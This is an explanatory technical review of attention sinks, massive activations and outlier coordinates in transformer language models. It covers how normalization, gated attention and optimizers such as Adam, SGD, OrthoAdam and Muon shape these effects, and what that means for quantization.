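RMSNorm rescales each vector to length √d, or 64 when d is 4,096, so no coordinate can exceed √d in magnitude. A token with spikes of 2,400 and 800 and small values elsewhere comes out at about 60.7 and 20.2 in those two coordinates and close to zero in the rest. A token with spikes of 1,800 and 600 comes out the same. Because the ratios between spikes are nearly fixed, RMSNorm turns all spike tokens into almost the same vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed this in Llama 2 7B, where the cosine similarity between different spike tokens approaches 1 after the early block.

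The spike token's key is h W_K. Since h has only a few large coordinates, the key is a weighted sum of the same few rows of W_K in every text. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens are closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the spike token gets the highest score at almost every position and becomes a sink. In other heads, the queries are just as close to the ordinary keys, and no sink forms. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key is shorter than the others, so its high scores come from its small angle to the queries.

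The same paper reports that the first token's value is small too. This determines what a sink does to a head's output. If the sink is token 1 and its value is close to zero, the weighted sum for token i becomes

Σ_j a_ij v_j ≈ (1 − a_i1) × m_i

where v_j is the value of token j and m_i is the weighted average of the other tokens' values, with their weights rescaled to sum to 1. A head that gives 95 percent of its attention to the sink writes only 5 percent of what it otherwise would. The sink works like a volume control.

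Mao and colleagues tested whether the spike causes the sink. For each of ten sentences, they changed only coordinate 894 of the first token, at the input to the block that makes the spike. When the coordinate had its normal value, the first token received 89 percent of the attention in the next layer. When they set it to −7.5 or below, this fell to about 46 percent, and at strongly negative values the massive activations disappeared. Some of the remaining 46 percent may not be a sink, because early tokens have few others to attend to. In a ten-token sentence, perfectly uniform attention would still give the first token 29 percent on average.

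### Models trained without spikes or sinks

A trained model already relies on its spikes, so removing them doesn't show whether it could have learned to work without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, and changed one part of the design at a time. They measured sinks by the sink ratio, which is the share of heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30 percent of the attention on average.

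| Change to the model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich norm with QKNorm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gated attention, one gate per coordinate | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gated attention, one gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gated attention, one gate per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
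| One gate per head, same for all inputs | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Attention in place of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Heads of size 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The usual design, pre-norm, normalizes the input to each block but not its output. Sandwich norm adds a second RMSNorm at the output, so no block can write an enormous value to the residual stream. The QKNorm version normalizes the queries and keys instead of the attention block's whole input. With both changes, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 92, while the sink ratio barely changed.

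DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with γ tanh(αx) + β, applied to each coordinate separately, where α is another learned number. A large coordinate then doesn't affect the others, so a spike can't turn the token into a sparse, constant vector. The model still used the first token as a sink, even more than before, but learned another way to mark it, so sinks don't require spikes.

Gated attention controls how much each head contributes by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token's vector. With a separate gate for each head or each coordinate, sinks and spikes both nearly disappeared and perplexity stayed the same. When the gate didn't depend on the input, the sinks remained almost intact. This is good evidence that sinks act as a gate, and that the gate has to depend on the context.

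Feed-forward blocks amplify spikes quickly, but a model can produce spikes without them. When attention blocks replaced the feed-forward blocks, spikes built up over several layers and still reached 637. Without weight decay, which normally keeps weights small, spikes grew to more than 12,000 and the sink ratio fell. Larger spikes needn't produce more sinks, because normalization already makes the token's vector nearly constant at ordinary spike sizes.

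Head size mattered more than any other attention setting. Small heads have fewer dimensions for separating the sink's key from the other keys, which fits the geometric account, but they also made the model worse overall.

### What sinks might be for

A sink lets an attention head reduce its output. Researchers disagree about why this is useful, although their explanations could all be true.

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, proposed that an attention sink lets a head do nothing. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head can't give every token zero weight, even when it has nothing relevant to add. In BERT, they found heads that gave almost all their attention to separators and punctuation. The value vectors of those tokens were small, so the heads added little to the output. More than 97 percent of the outliers they recorded in two late layers were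 at such tokens.

They argue that this behaviour also explains why outliers become so large. If 500 other tokens have equal scores, the sink's score has to be 10.8 higher than theirs to leave them 1 percent of the attention in total. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training keeps increasing the gap. LayerNorm shrinks the values entering the attention block, so the feed-forward block before it has to produce ever larger values to keep the gap wide.

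To test this, they trained models whose attention heads could more easily do nothing. One design, clipped softmax, slightly stretches the range of the attention weights and then clips values below 0 or above 1. In one of the settings they tried on BERT, a weight a becomes 1.03a − 0.03, or zero if that is negative, so every weight below about 0.029 becomes zero. This reduced the largest activation from 735 to 20, and perplexity after 8-bit rounding of weights and activations from 1,294 to 4.55. The other design gives each head a gate. In a 125-million-parameter OPT model, it reduced the largest activation from 340 to 8.7 and the rounded model's perplexity from 21.2 to 16.0.

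Clipped softmax failed on OPT. It reduced the largest activation but raised the rounded model's perplexity to 37.2, and the paper gives no explanation for this. Gating worked less well at a larger size. In a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT, it lowered perplexity after rounding from 990 to 30, still far above the unrounded model's 12.2.

Barbero and colleagues think sinks limit how much tokens mix. Each attention layer adds information from other tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to tell apart. They derive an upper bound on how much a small change to token i can affect the final vector of token j. The bound is a constant times a sum over all paths from i to j through the layers, where each path contributes the product of its attention weights. Attention that goes to a sink leaves less for the other paths, so the change spreads less. They treat the attention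 weights as fixed, although in a real model the change would alter them too.

"Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" measured how far the effect of changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", spread in Gemma 7B. The effect spread much further without the start marker. The paper also predicted more sinks in larger models. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a very strong sink was 46 percent at 8 billion parameters, 73 percent at 70 billion and 78 percent at 405 billion.

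One of their experiments shows how much a model can depend on its sink. They trained a 120-million-parameter model with the start marker always first. When they left the marker out at test time, the sink ratio fell from 91 percent to nearly zero and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed marker used whatever token came first as its sink, and did no worse when the marker was missing.

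The do-nothing account also fits one of their examples. A head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. The start marker has the smallest value vector in that example. A head like this may limit mixing simply because it adds little when its pattern is absent, so the two theories are hard to separate.

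The explanations make different predictions about training on long texts. If sinks limit mixing, longer training texts should produce more of them. Barbero and colleagues found this in small models, which had almost no sinks when trained on 128 tokens at a time and many when trained on longer texts. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found almost no trend at 7 billion parameters, with sink ratios of 42, 46 and 46 percent for maximum lengths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. When they computed the training loss only at positions beyond 1,024, the ratio fell to 13 percent.

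They conclude that sinks mainly help heads that specialize in nearby tokens, by letting the model ignore distant tokens when they aren't useful. But a sink takes weight from near and far tokens in the same proportion, because the ratio of two softmax weights depends only on their own scores. It can therefore reduce a head's output to almost nothing, but it can't make the head favour nearby tokens. They also measured sinks in 64-token texts, at positions where these models had never been trained to predict anything, so the low ratio may not hold for the long texts the models were trained on.

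### Are outliers essential to training?

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that a model also uses outlier dimensions as a volume control, to shrink all the other coordinates through RMSNorm. The outlier itself contributes little afterwards because its entry in γ is tiny. In one of their models, with 24.6 billion parameters, coordinate 304 was large for every token, and its entry in γ went as low as 0.004 while most others stayed near 1.

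They also give an upper limit for the effect. Let r be the outlier's magnitude divided by the length of the whole vector. If its entry in γ is close to zero and no other entry exceeds 1, then

RMS(output) ≤ √(1 − r²)

When r is 0.8, the output can be at most 0.6, and when r is 0.99, at most 0.14. The model can therefore scale the other coordinates up or down by changing the size of one. A sink has the same effect in attention, because its high score reduces the weight on other tokens while its own value adds almost nothing.

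Qiu and colleagues conclude that this "outlier-driven rescaling" is essential for training. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that one can suppress spikes or sinks separately without measurably harming language modelling. Differences in what each team put in place of the outliers explain most of this conflict.

Qiu and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 1.964, with activations as large as 6,000. Training broke down when they capped all activations at 10 or 100, and a cap of 1,000 raised the loss slightly, to 1.970. Capping removes the outliers without giving the model another way to rescale.

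Once they added gated attention, the model could train even with a cap of 10, and its loss was 1.960, compared with 1.957 without the cap. They also designed GatedNorm, a small network after each RMSNorm that multiplies every coordinate by a learned number between 0 and 1. With both kinds of gate, the largest activation was 430 and the loss fell to 1.951, lower than in the ordinary model. Their results suggest that training needs some way to rescale, and that outliers are only the way the standard design provides. They do not explain why training needs rescaling.

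This explains why gated attention did not hurt performance in Sun, Canziani and colleagues' experiments, since it replaced the sink with a gate. Sandwich norm kept both softmax and RMSNorm, and the sinks remained. The two teams' results with DynamicTanh are harder to reconcile. It left perplexity unchanged in the 7-billion-parameter model but raised the loss to 2.216 in the 2-billion-parameter model, equivalent to about 29 percent higher perplexity.

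The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, may account for much of this. Qiu and colleagues trained their ordinary model at 0.0043. DynamicTanh broke down at that rate and worked only at 0.0005. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used an even lower rate, 0.0003, for their baseline. Removing RMSNorm may therefore reduce the learning rate a model can tolerate more than it reduces the model's final quality. The 2-billion-parameter comparison can't separate these two effects, because it compared a DynamicTanh model trained at a low rate with an ordinary model trained at the rate that suited it.

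How a model avoids outliers affects how well it can be quantized. Qiu and colleagues also tried PreAffine, a learned vector that enlarges chosen coordinates just before RMSNorm, so that the residual stream needn't contain large values. They tested three versions of a 24.6-billion-parameter model with gated attention, rounding weights and activations to 4 bits. The average score on 11 benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with gated attention alone, by 1.2 points with GatedNorm added and by 2.8 points with PreAffine added. PreAffine had only moved the large values elsewhere, where they still interfered with rounding.

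*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion from a different design, which splits the residual stream into one part for intermediate work and a protected part from which the model computes its output. If massive activations existed only because one stream has to serve both purposes, the protected part should have had none. But in models with 160 and 290 million parameters, an outlier appeared there too, and it was about three times larger at the first token than on average. Vemula takes this as evidence that outliers have a function.

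They may well have one, but a second stream doesn't give the model another way to reduce the output of attention heads, so there was little reason to expect the outlier to disappear. In the same experiments, normalizing the queries and keys at 290 million parameters reduced the outlier from 28 to 7 times the median coordinate, with about the same perplexity. The ordinary model's outlier was also no larger at the first token than elsewhere, which makes it an outlier dimension and a poor baseline for studying massive activations.

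Weakening the sinks can even improve a trained model. Shi and colleagues masked some of the coordinates with large γ at the input to attention in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. This weakened its sinks without removing them, and scores on five benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points.

Some released models already have no massive activations. Qiu and colleagues examined Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention, and found that its largest activation was 38.5. OpenAI's GPT-OSS also has no massive activations, but it instead uses learned sink scores that take up attention without belonging to any token. Both models still have outlier dimensions. In Qwen3-Next, coordinate 1572 is consistently larger than all the others across tokens, even though no spike or strong sink depends on it.

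## Why do outliers fall on single coordinates?

A transformer can compute the same output in any rotated basis, so an outlier could act as a fixed bias or a scaling factor along any direction, not only along a single coordinate. Nearly all directions involve many coordinates. In d dimensions, the entries of a typical unit vector are about 1/√d in size.

In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a spike of 2,600 falls on just one of the model's 4,096 coordinates. If a feature of that size pointed in a random direction, it would put about 2,600/√4,096, or 41, on each coordinate, and almost never more than 200 on any of them.

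Something in the architecture or the training must therefore distinguish the coordinates from other directions. In 2023, Nelson Elhage, Robert Lasenby and Christopher Olah of Anthropic tried to identify it.

### Kurtosis as a test for a privileged basis

They needed a way to measure whether a model favours its coordinates, and chose kurtosis. For one token's activation vector x, with mean μ, it is

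kurtosis = mean_j (x_j − μ)⁴ / (mean_j (x_j − μ)²)²

The fourth power makes kurtosis very sensitive to a few large values. Kurtosis is about 4,096 if one of 4,096 coordinates is large and the rest are zero, and 1 if half the coordinates are 1 and half are −1. Multiplying the vector by a constant doesn't change its kurtosis.

The coordinates of a random direction have a kurtosis of about 3. The standard way to generate a random direction is to draw each coordinate independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², then rescale the vector to length 1. This works because independent normal values with mean 0 and equal variance have no preferred direction. The distribution's fourth moment is 3σ⁴, so its kurtosis is 3σ⁴/(σ²)² = 3. Sums of independent normal values are also normal, so a vector that combines many features in random directions should also have a kurtosis of about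 3. Many papers subtract 3 and report the "excess kurtosis", which is about 0 for these vectors.

A kurtosis well above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, because features could lie along the coordinates and happen to have normally distributed values. A kurtosis of 3 also doesn't mean that every direction is equally strong. Randomly rotating a vector with one huge coordinate lowers its kurtosis to about 3 without changing its length.

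### What Anthropic ruled out

The Anthropic team trained a 200-million-parameter model whose residual stream had 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of them exceeded a magnitude of 6 somewhere in a batch of 128 texts. Average kurtosis was far above 3, the value for a normal distribution. When the team randomly rotated the same activations, the kurtosis dropped to almost exactly 3, so the large values depended on the choice of axes.

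Outliers can line up with coordinates without LayerNorm. It was an obvious possible cause, since its mean subtraction and its learned scales both depend on the axes. The team replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has one learned scale for the whole vector, which makes the operation identical in every rotated basis. The model performed as well as before, and its kurtosis was similar or higher.

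Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding a small number to a very large one loses some of the small number's digits, so a model might benefit from keeping large features on separate coordinates. To test this, the team took the trained model with the new normalization and applied a random rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The rotations changed the baseline loss of 3.02 by far less than the usual difference between training runs with different random seeds.

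The paper is best known for showing that the residual stream has a privileged basis, but the trained model worked just as well in a random basis. Only its training had favoured the original one.

Limited precision could still have influenced training through the gradients, so the team trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These rotations made the weights inside each layer use different axes from the stream. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different one for every read and write. Both reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary model.

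| Model | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis in the layers' own axes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | far above 3 | far above 3 |
| Shared rotation | about 3 | similar to the ordinary model |
| Independent rotations | about 3 | slightly raised, mainly in early layers |

When all layers shared one rotation, the outliers lined up with the axes of the weights instead of the axes of the stream. This is strong evidence against the precision hypothesis, because rounding would matter most in the stream, where the outputs of different layers add up. When each layer had an independent rotation, so that the layers' axes pointed in different directions in the stream, the outliers nearly disappeared. This suggests that outliers grow large only when the axes of many layers line up.

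The strongest remaining explanation was the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights during training. The team had used Adam, which computes a separate step size for every weight. They considered Adam the likely cause but said they hadn't proved it.

### Why Adam's steps depend on the axes

An optimizer starts from the gradient g, which lists how much the loss would change with each weight. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, takes a step in the opposite direction:

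w ← w − ηg

Here η is the learning rate. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, with each entry squared separately. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, the update is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

The β's set how quickly the averages change, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes a weight with consistently small gradients move about as far as one with consistently large gradients.

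Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient is (3, 4) and η is 0.1. SGD changes the weights by −(0.3, 0.4). On its first step, Adam divides each entry of the gradient by its absolute value, so it changes the weights by −(0.1, 0.1).

If we describe the same two weights with axes along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the gradient becomes (5, 0). SGD takes a step of −(0.5, 0), which is the same step as before written in the new coordinates. Adam takes a step of −(0.1, 0), which is −(0.06, 0.08) in the old coordinates. Adam's step has changed in direction and length, although the loss is the same.

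*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Zhang, Maes and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "rotation equivariance" for a property that SGD has and Adam lacks. If you rotate the starting weights and the loss function together, a rotation-equivariant optimizer follows the same path as before, rotated in the same way. The paper proves that SGD has this property even with momentum, which replaces the gradient with a running average of gradients.

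Adam's updates depend on the choice of axes because Adam squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring then rotating gives a different result from rotating then squaring. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) points out that reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs does not cause this problem. Adam therefore treats all the axes alike but treats them differently from the directions between them. This is consistent with the two copies of BERT-base whose outliers have different positions and signs, since Adam does not determine which coordinates become outliers.

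Singh also demonstrated the difference inside attention heads. A head's scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, so applying the same rotation to both doesn't change the model's output. Singh trained pairs of transformers that started identical except for such rotations. The two models in a pair stayed equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56 percent.

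Much simpler models show the same sensitivity. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) trained a small classifier on rotated data. At almost every rotation angle, Adam-type methods found a decision boundary further from the ideal one than gradient descent did.

Adam benefits somewhat from the usual axes. Zhang and colleagues found that a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained 16 percent more slowly when they ran Adam in a random rotation of all its weights. Anthropic's rotated models trained as well as unrotated ones, but their rotations mixed only the coordinates of the residual stream. When Zhang and colleagues mixed only the weights leading into the same neuron, training was no slower.

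### Training without Adam's axes

If Adam is responsible, training the same model with SGD should prevent the alignment. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis rises above 100 with Adam and stays at about 0 with SGD. Even at this size, the comparison takes a lot of compute, because SGD needs about 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same loss.

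In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared more optimizers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, including their own, OrthoAdam. It draws a fixed random orthogonal matrix Q for each set of weights, computes Adam's step from the rotated gradient Qg, and multiplies that step by Qᵀ to rotate it back. The optimizer still has preferred axes, but they no longer coincide with the model's coordinates.

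They also changed the softmax function by adding 1 to its denominator, so that attention weights can sum to less than 1 and a head doesn't need a sink. In the table, "shared" means the normalization has one learned scale for the whole vector. They trained the SGD models eight times as long as the others.

| Optimizer | Normalization scale | Softmax | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
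| Adam | shared | changed | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | shared | changed | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
| SGD with momentum | shared | changed | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | shared | changed | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| OrthoAdam | shared | changed | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |
| Adam | per coordinate | changed | 26.6 | 230.4 | 628.6 |
| OrthoAdam | per coordinate | changed | 26.7 | 380.9 | 737.2 |
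| OrthoAdam | shared | ordinary | 27.3 | 323.0 | 726.4 |

RMSProp divides by √v as Adam does but doesn't average the gradient. It still produced outliers, which suggests that the division causes them. OrthoAdam kept most of Adam's speed and reduced kurtosis to 3.

Plain SGD also produced a worse model, which could explain its result. But with longer training, SGD with momentum reached a lower perplexity than Adam, and its kurtosis was only 5. OrthoAdam is stronger evidence because it differs from Adam only in the axes it uses.

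OrthoAdam may have moved the large feature off a single coordinate without removing it. If the model has 768 coordinates, the usual width for a GPT-2 of this size, a single value of 432 spread along a random direction would have a largest coordinate of about 50, close to the 43.5 in the table. The SGD models had much smaller maxima, so they may lack such a strong direction.

The normalization also matters. When it kept a separate scale for each coordinate, OrthoAdam had no benefit, and kurtosis was even higher than with Adam. In Anthropic's experiment, outliers persisted under Adam even though the normalization had only one scale. Per-coordinate step sizes and per-coordinate scales each seem to be enough to make outliers fall on single coordinates, so a model has to avoid both to prevent this.

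The effect of softmax is harder to explain. Restoring the ordinary softmax brought kurtosis back up to 323, even though softmax receives only dot products, which don't change under rotation, and so shouldn't favour any coordinates. In a longer run of the same model, most of the remaining outliers were at the first token, where kurtosis averaged 446, compared with 20 at other tokens. In a Llama-type model of similar size, OrthoAdam with ordinary softmax left kurtosis at about 170 even outside the first token, the same as with Adam.

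Kaul and colleagues describe attention sinks and outliers as unrelated problems, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Something else in these models must still favor the individual coordinates, and the paper doesn't identify it.

In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the two changes together reduced kurtosis outside the first token from 352 to 3.0, while perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the ordinary model's perplexity to 3,578, but the changed model's only to 13.6.

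### Shampoo, SOAP and Muon

Other optimizers avoid fixed axes by calculating new ones from the gradient. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, show that several of them have roughly the same form. If G is the gradient of a weight matrix W, the step is

ΔW = −η R f(RᵀG)

where the columns of R are the eigenvectors of GGᵀ, the directions in which the gradient is strongest, second strongest and so on. For the optimizer SOAP, f is Adam. If someone rotates the stream, G rotates, R rotates with it, and the step comes out as the rotated version of the original. Such methods needn't be slow. Gong and colleagues trained models with up to 8 billion active parameters using their own variant, and it was about 1.3 times as efficient as AdamW, the standard version of Adam.

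He, Noci and colleagues, in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, tested SOAP on a 125-million-parameter OPT model with ordinary LayerNorm. Their version of kurtosis first averages each coordinate's squared activation over many tokens, so its minimum is 1 and its values can't be compared with the figures above. Switching from AdamW to SOAP lowered this kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1. Perplexity improved from 15.4 to 14.8 before rounding, and from 59.0 to 16.4 after rounding weights and activations to 8 bits.

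He, Noci and colleagues also made Adam less adaptive by raising ε. When ε is much larger than √v, every weight has nearly the same step size and Adam behaves like SGD with momentum. In a 7-billion-parameter model, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ cut the peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10, but the model learned much more slowly. Kurtosis also stayed below 10 in a model of the same size without the usual normalization layers, which was trained with AdamW at its default ε and performed just as well. They conclude that extreme outliers come from the combination of normalization layers and per-coordinate step sizes.

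Muon is the most widely used of these newer optimizers, and a version of it was used to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Any gradient matrix G can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ holds the strengths of the directions. Muon replaces G with UVᵀ, which makes all the strengths equal. Rotating G rotates UVᵀ in the same way, so Muon has no preferred axes. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), developers usually combine Muon with Adam, which still trains the embeddings, the stored vectors that start each token's residual stream.

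This remaining use of Adam matters. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained six versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each. The last column gives perplexity after rounding weights, activations and the key-value cache to 4 bits.

| Training method | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity at 4 bits |
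|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 11.4 | about 80,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575 | 11.4 | about 10,000 |
| Muon for everything | 361 | 11.7 | about 800,000 |
| Muon and Adam, single-scale normalization | 67 | 11.2 | 44.2 |
| Muon and Adam, embedding projection | 703 | 12.3 | 114.6 |
| Muon and Adam, both changes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.6 |

The embedding projection is a learned matrix between the embeddings and the stream. Adam still favours the coordinates of the embeddings, but the projection mixes them before they reach the stream, much as Anthropic's rotations did. Muon on its own barely helped, because Adam still trained the embeddings and the normalization still had a separate scale for each coordinate. Using Muon for everything left only the separate scales, and kurtosis was lower but still large. With both problems addressed, kurtosis stayed near zero even in a run of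 a trillion tokens.

*Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) complicates this account. It compares six optimizers on models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and measures outliers by the ratio of the largest activation to the median. Models trained with Muon had the lowest ratio, as expected, but those trained with Shampoo had the highest, even though Shampoo is closely related to SOAP and, by Singh's analysis, respects rotations exactly.

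Two differences could explain the disagreement. The models kept a separate normalization scale for each coordinate, which can create outliers independently of the optimizer. The comparison also used activations near the end of the model, while He, Noci and colleagues averaged over all layers. They had noticed that the final layer's kurtosis was similar whether or not a model was otherwise prone to outliers.

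A high ratio didn't make Shampoo's models harder to quantize either. At 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy after 4-bit rounding was 63.9 percent for Shampoo, 62.5 for AdamW and 47.8 for Muon, although all three models had the same loss before rounding. Avoiding outliers therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will stay accurate after rounding.

### Limits of the evidence

The strongest evidence that Adam causes outliers to fall on single coordinates comes from the smallest models. The direct comparisons with SGD used models with 12 million and 130 million parameters, and He, Noci and colleagues tested SOAP only at about that size. The largest models trained with OrthoAdam, or with the full set of changes that included Muon, had 1.4 billion parameters, but those runs also used a new normalization. Kimi K2 is far larger and used Muon, but it isn't a test of training without Adam if Adam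 still trained its embeddings.

Changing the optimizer only for fine-tuning may have little effect on outliers. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam and Muon for fine-tuning on eight tasks. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four tasks, slightly lower with Adam on two, and tied on the other two.

The symmetry argument also doesn't explain why a few coordinates grow so large. It shows that Adam can favour the axes, but an optimizer could do that and still leave all the coordinates about the same size. Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights in Adam-trained models acted on the outlier coordinates, so these weights must have received unusually large updates during training.

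He, Noci and colleagues split the change in kurtosis at each update into terms proportional to the learning rate η, η² and higher powers. They found that the terms in η² and higher powers were the main cause of kurtosis growth. Those terms shrink fastest when η is reduced, which fits their finding that a lower learning rate produces smaller outliers. Vlassis and colleagues saw the same trend with every optimizer they tested, including those with no preferred axes.

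## Do ordinary features also line up with coordinates?

Adam and per-coordinate normalization scales can push outliers onto single coordinates, but this doesn't imply that a model also represents ordinary features that way, with one coordinate for animals and another for French. A coordinate can be large without having a meaning that a person could name. Even if a few coordinates do have clear meanings, most concepts could still lie along directions that mix thousands of coordinates.

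The evidence so far mainly concerns size rather than meaning. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Dewage and colleagues found 54 stream coordinates, out of 4,096, with unusually large attention weights in at least three layers. Coordinate 1512 stands out in the output matrices of all 32 layers, which shows that attention can write heavily to it, but not what it represents, if anything. BERT's coordinate 381 is a better example of meaning, since its value varies with how common a token is. But it is one coordinate out of 768, and an outlier, so it may not be typical.

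The claim that most concepts lie along coordinates is much stronger. It implies that a typical feature's direction has one entry close to 1 and the rest close to 0.

### Neurons have axes of their own

Feed-forward neurons are a better place to look for meaningful coordinates, because the architecture treats each neuron separately. Many older models apply GELU, a smooth version of ReLU, to each neuron's input. Many newer ones use SwiGLU, described earlier, which computes neuron i as SiLU(a_i) × b_i.

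Rotating the neurons without changing the model would require rotating their inputs, applying the nonlinearity f and then undoing the rotation in W_out. This works only if f(zR) = f(z)R for every input z. GELU does not meet this condition, for the same reason as ReLU. SwiGLU does not meet it either, because it multiplies two vectors, a and b, coordinate by coordinate. Consider a block with two neurons, ignoring SiLU. If a and b are both (1, 1), the neurons are (1, 1), a vector of length 1.41. Rotating a and b by 45 degrees turns each into (1.41, 0), so the neurons become (2, 0), which has length 2. Rotations preserve length, so no rotation can turn this back into the original.

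One can still reorder the neurons. In SwiGLU, the sign of a neuron is also arbitrary, because one can flip the sign of b_i and compensate in W_out. Neither change mixes neurons. Rotating the residual stream doesn't mix them either, because the counter-rotated W_in gives every neuron the same input as before.

This makes neurons a natural unit of analysis, though it doesn't guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that relatively few neurons are needed to describe a model's circuits. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) treats a feature as a small set of neurons, given by a vector z with few nonzero entries. It then computes the stream direction that most activates those neurons, W_in z, and the direction they write to, z W_out. Each direction is a weighted sum of vectors with d entries, so a feature that uses only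 a few neurons can still involve every coordinate of the stream.

### The case for meaningful stream coordinates

Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims* argues that residual stream coordinates have meanings and that we can read them without training anything. On this account, a coordinate's sign encodes the content, and its magnitude encodes the model's confidence.

The method runs each token in the vocabulary through the model on its own and records only the signs of its activations at one layer. For a category such as animals, it takes 50 example tokens. If p is the share of these tokens that are positive at some coordinate, and q is the share of the whole vocabulary, the coordinate's score is

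score = (1 + |p − q|) / 2

The category's pattern consists of the coordinates that score at least 0.75 and the expected sign of each. The more of these signs a new token shares, the better it matches the category.

Nalagatla tested this on 175 categories in four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The sign patterns had an average AUC of 0.975 to 0.993, where AUC is the probability that a random token from the category scores higher than a random token from outside it, and guessing gives 0.5. In a direct comparison, the sign patterns reached 0.9814 and a trained linear probe 0.9997. This means the sign patterns ranked 1.9 percent of pairs wrongly, about 60 times the probe's 0.03 percent.

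The signs of the coordinates also contain much of the information needed to predict the next token. When Nalagatla set every magnitude in the final vector to 1 and kept the signs, top-five accuracy was still 60 to 93 percent of the original. Shuffling the signs among the coordinates reduced accuracy to zero.

The most direct evidence comes from interventions by Nalagatla, who flipped the signs in a category's pattern late in the model and measured the scores of that category's tokens. The scores fell by 5 to 24 points in 18 of 20 combinations of model and category. Flipping an equal number of random coordinates changed them by at most 4.3 points. Flipping another category's pattern, excluding the coordinates the two patterns shared, had about as little effect as random flips.

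Another control forced the same coordinates to their expected signs and had little effect. Nalagatla takes this as evidence that sign matters rather than magnitude, but also notes that the large coordinates already had the expected signs, so this control barely changed the vector. The random flips changed the same number of coordinates as the targeted flips, but not necessarily by the same total amount. Flipping signs had an effect only when it covered about 200 to 500 coordinates at once, as would also be expected if the concept were a direction spread over many coordinates.

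A follow-up paper, *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026), improved the method by placing the start marker before each token. Without the marker, the number of detectable categories in Gemma 3 4B fell from 175 to 137. The paper attributes the drop to bare tokens being unfamiliar input. Massive activations may be a more specific cause, because a bare token is in first position, where many models give almost every token nearly the same normalized vector.

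### Would the signs work in any basis?

Signs preserve angles even in a random basis, so successful decoding from signs doesn't show that concepts line up with coordinates. Two vectors separated by an angle θ have opposite signs along a random axis with probability θ/π, because their signs differ only when the plane perpendicular to the axis passes between them. Two vectors 60 degrees apart therefore agree on about two thirds of their signs. With 2,560 random axes, the share of matching signs typically varies by about one percentage point, so counting matches measures the angle to within about 2 degrees. If concepts are directions, tokens that share a concept will share many signs whether or not those directions line up with coordinates.

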